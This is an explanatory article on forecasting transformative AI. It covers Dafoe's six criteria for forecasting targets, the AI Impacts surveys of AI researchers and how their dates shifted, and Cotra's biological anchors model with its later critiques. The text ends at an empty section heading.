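# Forecasting transformative AI: criteria, expert surveys, models and their record to 2026

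## Dafoe's six criteria for a useful AI forecast

Forecasting transformative AI means estimating when AI will reach capabilities that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, some build models that extrapolate computing power and other inputs, and some put precisely worded questions to expert panels or to the public on platforms such as Metaculus. Their dates can differ by decades, partly because they don't all forecast the same event. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out six criteria for choosing what to forecast.

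Transformative AI (TAI) usually means AI that causes change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe quotes that definition but sets a lower bar, AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", and calls the larger changes "revolutionary impacts". He prefers the lower bar partly because most people who saw the first steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary. A forecaster who uses the lower bar should expect TAI sooner. Dafoe's agenda defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can reason broadly across domains, though in principle it could still reason less well than an adult human. Other forecasters define AGI by test scores or by the jobs it can do, so a forecast date for AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

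### Why governance needs forecasts

Dafoe motivates the agenda with a scenario in which a leading laboratory comes to believe that a big push could give it superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. Everyone involved would still be unsure which capability would come first and how several small ones might combine. The order matters a good deal, because a world that gets AI advisers before AI capable of a decisive cyber attack has different options from one that gets them in the reverse order. Dafoe also thinks timing matters, because governments and firms may find it easier to commit to sharing the gains from AI now, while the stakes are fairly low and nobody knows who will end up with the wealth.

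Forecasting belongs to the first of the agenda's three research clusters, the technical landscape (the others cover AI politics and ideal governance). Under "Assessing AI Progress", Dafoe starts with measuring both the inputs to research (computing power, talent, data, insight, money) and what the resulting systems can do. The next step is modeling, which can be as simple as extending a trend. Dafoe cites an OpenAI estimate that the computation used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months over five years, but adds that extending a trend works only if the trend continues and the input corresponds to outcomes that matter. More complex models would treat AI progress as a function of all the inputs together. Forecasting then combines the measurements and models with expert judgment.

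The forecasting Dafoe saw in 2018 was much less orderly. Experts occasionally made "ad-hoc predictions", nobody measured how right or wrong they were, and the experts perhaps changed their minds informally afterwards. His own introduction uses expert predictions from a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave AI about a 10% chance of outdoing all humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25% within two. In a footnote, he warns against relying much on these estimates, since nobody knows whether the respondents are calibrated, that is, whether events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

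Dafoe wanted explicit theories, or at least schools of thought, from which people would derive many testable, comparable predictions and then score them over the years. One of his examples is a model that uses past performance and trends in inputs to predict how long AI will take to become superhuman at a task. If such a model failed, he remarks, researchers would at least have hard evidence of their ignorance. This approach requires suitable targets, the term forecasters use for the events or measurements they predict. The six criteria, in Appendix A of the agenda, apply to these targets.

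### The criteria in order

Dafoe's first criterion is relevance. Reaching the target should indicate an achievement that matters economically, for security, or as a technical step toward more transformative systems. For example, a high score on a test in which AI systems handle recorded customer-service calls would be economically relevant, because a system that could do this work would threaten many people's jobs. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the example of an irrelevant question, whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, which will have an indisputable answer but has no bearing on AI.

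The target should also be an accurate indicator. Writing E for the important event and Y for the target being reached, Dafoe asks that P(Y given E) and P(not Y given not E) both be close to 1. Let E be "AI is about to take over most customer-service work" and Y a pass on the call-handling test. A forecaster gives E a 20% chance and believes that the test is right nine times in ten either way, so that both probabilities are 0.9. By Bayes' rule,

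P(E given Y) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

If a system passes, the forecaster's probability of E rises from 20% to about 69%. But if developers can game the test, for example by training on calls very similar to those in it, systems may often pass without being able to serve real customers. If P(not Y given not E) falls to 0.5 as a result, the denominator grows to 0.58 and a pass raises the probability of E only to about 31%. Gaming makes much less difference when no system passes. The probability of E then falls to about 3% with the sound test and about 5% with the gamed one, because a system with the real capability would still nearly always pass. Dafoe names another source of noise. A target may take on symbolic importance, so that researchers reach it early simply because they all concentrate on it.

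Third, the target must be well specified. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, calls this the clairvoyance test: a person who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking for clarification. "AI will take over customer service" fails because it doesn't specify what share of calls, in which countries, or with how much human help. The written rules that settle such points are called resolution criteria, and they can take some work to write. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a question about AI systems depriving people of civil or economic powers by 2030. It lists several ways this could happen, including AI systems in some country preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Dafoe also accepts targets that rest on human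 judgment, provided that different judges would probably agree.

Next, the target should be somewhat probable in the near term. Entropy gives the size of the effect. A yes-or-no question to which a forecaster assigns probability p yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information when it resolves. At 50% that is 1 bit and at 10% about 0.47. At 1% it is about 0.08, so a forecaster would need a dozen such questions to learn as much as from one at even odds. Dafoe's worry was a list made up entirely of such improbable targets, from which people would learn almost nothing as year after year none of them came true.

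He makes an exception for long shots on which forecasters disagree. If one forecaster gives an event 40% and everyone else gives it 1%, the dissenter expects to learn 0.97 bits from the outcome, nearly as much as from a coin toss. The others expect to learn little, though they would learn 6.6 bits if the event occurred. How informative a target is therefore depends on the forecaster. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports on an exchange between people worried about AI risk and people skeptical of it, the two groups would learn most from fairly different questions. The worried group's most informative questions tended to concern alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals, while the skeptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm.

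Learning how a target resolves may reveal less about the event that matters than about the target itself, so the requirements of accuracy and near-term probability need to be combined. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a measure called value of information, the expected fall in entropy about the event once the target resolves. In the customer-service example, the forecaster starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about E. The sound test removes 0.36 bits on average, and the gamed test removes only 0.09. But the gamed test has a 58% chance of a pass, against 26% for the sound one, so anyone who looked only for questions near 50% would pick the worse target.

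Finding good intermediate questions is also hard for language models. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose one for each of 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market price moved when the proposed question resolved. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. Stronger models have since replaced these three.

Dafoe calls the fifth property "epistemically temporally fractal". A fractal looks alike at small and large scales, and he wants targets for which forecasting well over a short period suggests forecasting well over a long one. That is more likely when the same causes operate throughout. Next year's price of computing power is a reasonable candidate. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) point out that Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip,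 was a strong guide for nearly 50 years, whereas Tetlock and a co-author put the limit of geopolitical forecasting at roughly five years.

There is little direct evidence on this property. In 2022 a tournament on existential risk collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with people's views of the risks up to 2100. Short-run scores are therefore little help in deciding whose long-run view to trust, though short-run skill may still carry over, since no question about 2100 has resolved. The questions were also poor at separating good forecasters from bad ones. Many concerned improbable events or slow-moving quantities, and individual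 forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Dafoe expected roughly this problem with targets that have tiny probabilities. The questions that resolve in 2030 should provide a better test.

Dafoe's last criterion applies to the whole set of forecasting targets, which together should be as informative as possible. Two independent questions at even odds yield 2 bits, but if they always have the same answer, they yield only 1. Questions about reaching 70% and 75% on the same benchmark overlap almost this much. Dafoe suggests covering the different causal routes to an important achievement, which for customer service might mean one target on speech, one on the cost of running the system and one on firms' willingness to use it. Karger and colleagues describe a similar exercise from 2015, in which experts nominated early signs that AI would disrupt white-collar work by about 2040.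 The experts looked for signs that correlated strongly with the outcome and weakly with one another.

Much of the list has since become standard advice for the people and AI systems that write forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, includes instructions to write subquestions that are unambiguous and resolvable, have "high entropy", and are "diverse and orthogonal".

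### Where the criteria conflict

Few forecasting targets do well on all six criteria. The most relevant events are usually the hardest to specify and the least likely to happen soon. For example, the 2022 tournament asked whether AGI would exist by 2030. To make the question resolvable, the organizers required the philosopher Nick Bostrom to affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The question is highly relevant, but its specification depends on one person's judgment, and at the superforecasters' 1%, the answer was expected to provide less than a tenth of a bit of information.

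Karger and colleagues call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. They recommend a portfolio in which some questions are easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance, and others are relevant but hard to resolve. They also give an example of accuracy conflicting with probability. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but it is so improbable that forecasters would learn almost nothing by asking about it. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far likelier but would barely change the risk. Useful questions ask about events between these two extremes.

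McCaslin and colleagues tested how much more informative carefully written forecasting questions can be. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how far the answer to each question would move their own forecasts. By these estimates, the purpose-built questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as comparable popular questions on two forecasting platforms. But there were only eight raters, and even the best purpose-built question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them, would settle only about 6% of their uncertainty. The best popular question would settle about 0.3%.

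Predictability can also conflict with relevance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that a language model's error in predicting text may fall smoothly as computation grows, which makes it easy to extrapolate, though nobody understood well what a given error rate implied for performance on actual tasks. Scores on those tasks matter more to decision makers but often move in jumps.

### What the criteria leave open

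The appendix gives criteria for judging targets. In section 2.3 of the agenda, Dafoe separately asks how well calibrated and accurate different groups of experts and different models are on different kinds of problem. He also asks how researchers should elicit expert judgments, adjust them and combine them into one forecast. Even if a target meets all six criteria, forecasters could give badly calibrated answers, or a poor method of averaging could spoil good ones.

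Gruetzemacher and colleagues took up both sides two years later with a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 rated research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The raters considered how best to validate forecasts of AI progress the most important question (4.62) and fairly feasible to study (3.84). They rated another question, how effective long-term forecasting can be, at 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score. Some of these averages come from only eight answers. The question closest to Dafoe's appendix, which forecasting targets matter most, has no score because the organizers accidentally left it off the rating form.

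The resulting agenda endorses Dafoe's criteria as guidelines but warns that creating targets that meet them "remains very difficult". It proposes checking the criteria against questions that Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys had already used, and asking decision makers which past targets would have helped them. The most common target is the date of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered this target too abstract and poorly defined for forecasts of its date to be very useful, and thought that expert surveys would be more useful for questions about events a few years away.

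## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Dafoe took his expert predictions from the first survey. Each time, Grace's team asked when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the target that Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought too abstract, and when they expected several dozen narrower achievements. Many questions stayed the same across surveys, so readers can track how opinion shifted. AI has since reached some of the narrower targets well before the dates researchers gave.

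### Whom AI Impacts asks, and what

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which was the largest. The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and a journal. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The team collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation was vague about the subject so that people with strong views on the future of AI would not be more likely to take part. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded much more often than people offered nothing, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

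No respondent answers every question. In the 2023 survey, questions were assigned at random: 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI, about 250 were asked about each of 39 narrower tasks, and a separate group of 774 answered on the full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI concerns every task, while FAOL is reached when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as jury service, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. A narrower task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

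For most of these targets there are two ways of asking. In the fixed-years wording, respondents give the probability that AI will reach the target within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities wording, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person gets one wording, at random, and keeps it throughout. (For HLMI the longest period is 40 years instead of 50. This was a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.)

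### From three answers to a curve

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 20% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 85% within 40. Grace and colleagues turn such answers into a complete forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb toward 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, a shape k and a scale θ, which is in years. When k = 2, the probability that HLMI arrives within t years is

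F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) e^(−t/θ).

With θ = 12 this comes to 20.3% at 10 years, 49.6% at 20 and 84.5% at 40, within half a percentage point of all three answers. A gamma curve generally can't pass exactly through three points, so the procedure uses the k and θ that minimize the squared errors in probability. The fitted curve also gives dates that the respondent didn't, in this case about 6 years for a 10% probability and about 47 years for 90%.

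To combine respondents, the team averages their probabilities year by year. If a second respondent's curve has the same shape but a scale of 60 years, it takes 101 years to reach 50%. The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 41 years, a date neither respondent would have named, since the first is then at 85% and the second at 15%. A headline such as "50% by 2047" is likewise the point where the averaged curve crosses 50%, and it may not be close to the date a typical researcher would give.

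In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave a lower probability that an event would have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. This is impossible, so the survey team removed those answers. Some people wrote "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years, and the team entered these as 100 million years.

### How the dates moved

The table also includes a separate 2019 survey, in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. The FAOL entry for 2016 is the median answer in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey. The later FAOL dates come from averaged curves, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 2016 entry.

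| Survey | Respondents | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | HLMI: 50% by 2061. FAOL: median answer of 100 years, or 2116 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | Recontacted members of the 2016 sample | HLMI: 50% by 2076; the same people had earlier said 2062 |
| 2022 | 738 | HLMI: 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060. FAOL: 50% by 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI: 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047. FAOL: 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
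| December 2024 | 1,580 | Solving a problem of Millennium Prize standing: median of about 2054 |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The 2019 respondents had become more cautious, but the shift was not statistically significant. Between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the HLMI date came forward by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. Grace and colleagues checked whether recruiting from more venues could explain the change, and found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had much the same opinions as the other respondents.

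Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. This is odd, given that the dates for automating everything came forward by 13 years or more. Respondents may have had firmer views on song-writing or laundry-folding than on "every task", and so revised them less.

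The most recent wave dates from December 2024. AI Impacts titled its summary *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In October 2025 Grace described the results as coming soon, but the paper did not appear until September 2026.

HLMI is not the same as transformative AI, since machines could in principle be able to do every task for some time before the world changed much. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. If these answers are right, such a transformation will probably follow HLMI, but perhaps a decade or more later.

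### Seventy years between two similar questions

In 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Read literally, the definitions suggest that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, unless an occupation involves more than its tasks.

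Because respondents were assigned questions at random, those who answered on FAOL should have held roughly the same views as those who answered on HLMI. A gap this large must therefore come from the questions rather than from disagreement among researchers. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing among them. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Only the FAOL respondents first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Considering specific jobs may have made full automation harder to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken "occupations" to involve more physical work than "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

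The HLMI results also contain a smaller inconsistency. "Every task" presumably includes solving famous open problems in mathematics, yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and did not reach a 50% chance of AI solving such problems until 2050. Many respondents seem not to have estimated the date of HLMI by working out which task would take longest.

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for probabilities by fixed years or years for fixed probabilities, although a respondent with a single curve, like the one in the worked example, would answer both versions consistently. In 2023 the fixed-year answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the fixed-probability answers implied the same chance within 17. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between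 roughly 2040 and 2057. Wording can't explain all of the change since 2022, because even the 34-year forecast is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

AI Impacts publishes the anonymized responses, so others can redo the calculations. Tom Adamczewski did this for the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast because he considered both to be about the automation of everything. He also replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve that fits the answers exactly, and took the median across respondents instead of the mean.

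| Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His reconstruction of the earlier method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, a little before the published 2116.)

Switching from the mean to the median can move the forecast by decades. Suppose a third respondent joins the two imaginary ones above and agrees with the slower one. The mean of the three curves reaches 50% after about 61 years, because the one optimist pulls it forward. The median reaches 50% only after 101 years, because the middle probability in any year is that of the slower pair. Extreme skeptics also hold the mean down. If 15% of respondents think that full automation will essentially never happen, their probabilities stay near zero and the mean can't rise much above 85%,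 however sure everyone else is. This is probably part of the reason the earlier method gives a date as late as 2843.

The median also has the drawback of ignoring how far apart the respondents are. Its curve can therefore suggest more certainty than the group has, and Adamczewski's dates for 20% and 80% are only 55 years apart. He wanted charts to show the range of individual responses as well, and considered this one of his most important changes. Much of the gap between 2047 and the single date of 2073 may come from including FAOL at all. Including it seems reasonable, since neither question is a better measure of what researchers think. Adamczewski found that the HLMI result, which gives the earlier date, has been reported far more widely, although Grace's team gives the two equal prominence.

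### Who responds, and whether they can forecast

Critics often object that most of the invited researchers never answered. In a comment on Grace's (2024) post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the risks of AI, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. This objection applies most directly to the questions about risk, but who takes part could also affect the forecast dates. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a different mix of countries would have produced a different forecast.

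In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods (2025), Grace writes that misunderstandings of this kind have led people to underrate how robust the surveys are, and accepts that her team's brief description of the 2022 wave may be partly to blame. The 2023 paper defends its 15% response rate in more detail. An earlier analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but also that rates fall as the list of invitations grows, to an expected 10% or so for lists of more than 20,000. By that standard 15% is respectable. The team also looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they can't show what the other 85% would have said about HLMI.

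Grace and colleagues largely concede another objection, that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. As far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly. They treat the effects of question wording as further evidence against accuracy. In an extreme case they cite from a related study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they had seen examples of the odds of improbable events. Grace and colleagues still think researchers' forecasts are worth having as one source among several, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and because the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. But averaging removes only errors that point in different directions,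 not a mistake that most of the field shares.

### The forecasts about mathematics

HLMI has not arrived, and the dates by which respondents gave it a 50% chance are decades away, so those forecasts can't yet be scored. Many of the narrower forecasts are also hard to score. In 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing site from scratch, and to write a song that listeners can't distinguish from a popular musician's new work. Early success would not show that these forecasts were wrong, because an event with a 50% chance of happening by 2028 could easily happen in 2025.

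Mathematics offers a much clearer test, because the forecast dates were so late. One task in the 2023 survey was to "Prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today". The combined forecast gave AI even odds of doing this within 22 years, by 2045. Another task was to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems chosen in 2000 that each carry a million-dollar prize. Respondents expected this to take 27 years, until 2050, which was longer than any other task on the list and a decade longer than installing the electrical wiring in a new house.

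According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. This was no earlier than the estimate a year before, despite further progress in AI.

AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month in which AI Impacts published that estimate, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, and asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop infinite values in a finite time. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof that it can develop infinite values when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, which would settle the prize question if correct. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, whose account appears in *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread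 on the forum LessWrong, had worked on the problem for a year with Levent Alpöge, using AI tools. He was concerned that OpenAI might have trained the model on their working sessions. If it had, the proof would have depended more on human mathematicians than one produced from scratch. But the survey question was about what a well-resourced laboratory could get AI to do, whatever human work the AI drew on.

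The result came 24 years before the 2023 date and about 28 years before the 2024 one. If the proof holds, it also meets the easier milestone, since any leading journal would want to publish a solution to a Millennium problem. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, so the test does not depend on this one proof.

A forecast whose median is decades too late can still be reasonable if the forecaster gave an early date a fair chance. Gamma curves give a rough estimate of that chance. With a median of 27 years and the shape from the worked example, the probability of success within three years is about 1.5%. With k = 1, which puts more weight on early dates, it is about 7%. Averaging the curves of a group that disagrees could give a somewhat higher probability. So the researchers considered what happened very unlikely, though they did not quite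 rule it out.

Many others made the same mistake. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd attributes his mistake partly to believing that solving hard problems with known answers, as AI systems do in benchmarks, was a long way from having new insights. Many of the survey's respondents may have believed the same, in which case averaging more than a thousand of their answers could not have corrected the error.

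The two mathematical milestones don't establish that the surveys' other dates are also 25 years too late. They count for little more than one test, since the same advances brought both forward, and they attract attention because the miss was so large. Wiring a house depends on robots, and proofs provide little evidence about progress in robotics. The result does undermine one assumption behind the longer forecasts, that computer and mathematical work would be among the last to be automated. When FAOL respondents named an occupation of this kind in 2023, they chose computer and mathematical jobs most often, with 91 answers, compared with 49 for management.

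## Cotra's biological anchors and later models

Survey respondents don't have to explain how they reached their dates, so it is hard to find the mistake when a date turns out badly wrong. Mistakes are easier to find in a model because anyone can check its inputs one at a time. The best-known model is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that could raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

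### From brains to a date

Cotra first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. For each later year, she lowers this figure to account for expected improvements in algorithms, estimates how much computation the largest project could buy, and calculates the probability that this is enough. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

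For a neural network, the first estimate comes from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience. Cotra puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and sets F ten times higher, because systems designed by humans may be less efficient. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. She puts it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K and α determine how much training experience a network of that size needs.

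H is the horizon length, or how much experience a system needs before one can tell whether a change improved its performance. For customer-service calls, this is a few minutes at most. But a transformative model may need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution took many generations to produce that ability, so the horizon could be months or years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. If 80% of the training data can go to the shortest tasks, 80% of the rest to the next shortest and so on, the overall horizon is about 15 minutes, but if the share is 20% at each step, it is 4.4 years.

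With a horizon of 8.8 hours (32,000 seconds), K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra draws each input from a range of values and gets a median of 3 × 10³⁴, which is fairly close for a model whose anchors span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). She weights each of the six anchors by the probability that it is the right guide.

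| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from infancy to about age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Median horizon of 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Median horizon of 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
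| Long-horizon network | Median horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The evolution figure assumes that 10²¹ worm-like ancestors were alive at any time, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second, for 10¹⁶ seconds. The lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises it by about three orders of magnitude, and then a little further, because she thinks some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if so little computation were enough. If none of the anchors is large enough, she assumes that no transformative model will arrive this century.

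To estimate the compute available, the model assumes that the largest project spends $1 billion in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, spending grows and hardware improves, but spending can't exceed 1% of the leading economy's GDP. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

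Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that these gave a 2% and a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036, compared with 18% on her best guess. When she released the report, Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030.

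### One input that was badly wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, extends the comparison to Cotra's model.

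Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centers. They made a small error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs, and a larger one by expecting algorithms to improve only about 1.3-fold a year, when the measured rate was 3-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as fast as they had expected effective compute to grow.

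A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, closing a gap of n orders of magnitude takes n / log₁₀(g) years. In 2020 the gap was about 12 orders of magnitude:

- at 3.6-fold a year, 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years;
- at 10.7-fold a year, 12 / 1.029 ≈ 12 years.

Correcting only the algorithms gives about 13 years, and correcting only the physical computation gives about 18. Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, which is earlier than Cotra's median partly because growth in her model slows as spending approaches its ceiling. Errors in the anchors matter much less. If the true requirement were a thousand times larger, the wait would be about five years longer at the slower rate and three years longer at the faster one. Alexander reports that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's answer, although critics had spent much of their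 effort on the stranger anchors.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress toward a transformative model, reasoning that many researchers had been working directly on image classification but nobody could yet work directly on a transformative task.

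Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the easy savings on a task like AlexNet's, but far more remained to be found at the frontier. Her forecast would still have been too low without the adjustment, because halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, which closes only about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3 on a logarithmic scale. Most of the error therefore came from relying on one unrepresentative task.

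When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast moved to 2030. This is some evidence that the model's structure was sound. However, Crox chose the inputs after seeing five more years of data, and nobody can yet check whether 2030 is right.

### Which critics were right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that a new paradigm would make the calculation obsolete, and that nobody could sensibly model such a paradigm as a steady gain in efficiency. Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerned assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. According to Alexander, no such paradigm had appeared by early 2026. The nearest candidate was the practice, from 2024, of letting models compute for longer before answering. This sped up AI progress on some measures, but Alexander considers the effect too small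 to explain the error in Cotra's model.

Yudkowsky also made a more general argument, which has held up better. If deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, people would have decades to look for a faster method, so transformative AI would probably arrive sooner. Deep learning itself progressed faster than Cotra expected.

The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. This objection has mattered little so far, because effective compute has grown so quickly for other reasons. But nostalgebraist also observed that the result depended on a few weakly supported numbers. One example, mentioned almost in passing, was algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter most.

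Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, raised the related problem that the model used fixed values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges. Changing the growth rate from 3.6 to 10.7 moves the date by a decade, so a forecaster unsure which is right should give a wide range of dates. Cotra's best guess gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2030. She had also considered aggressive settings that came much closer to later opinion, but she gave them little weight in her headline figures.

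### The AI Futures Model

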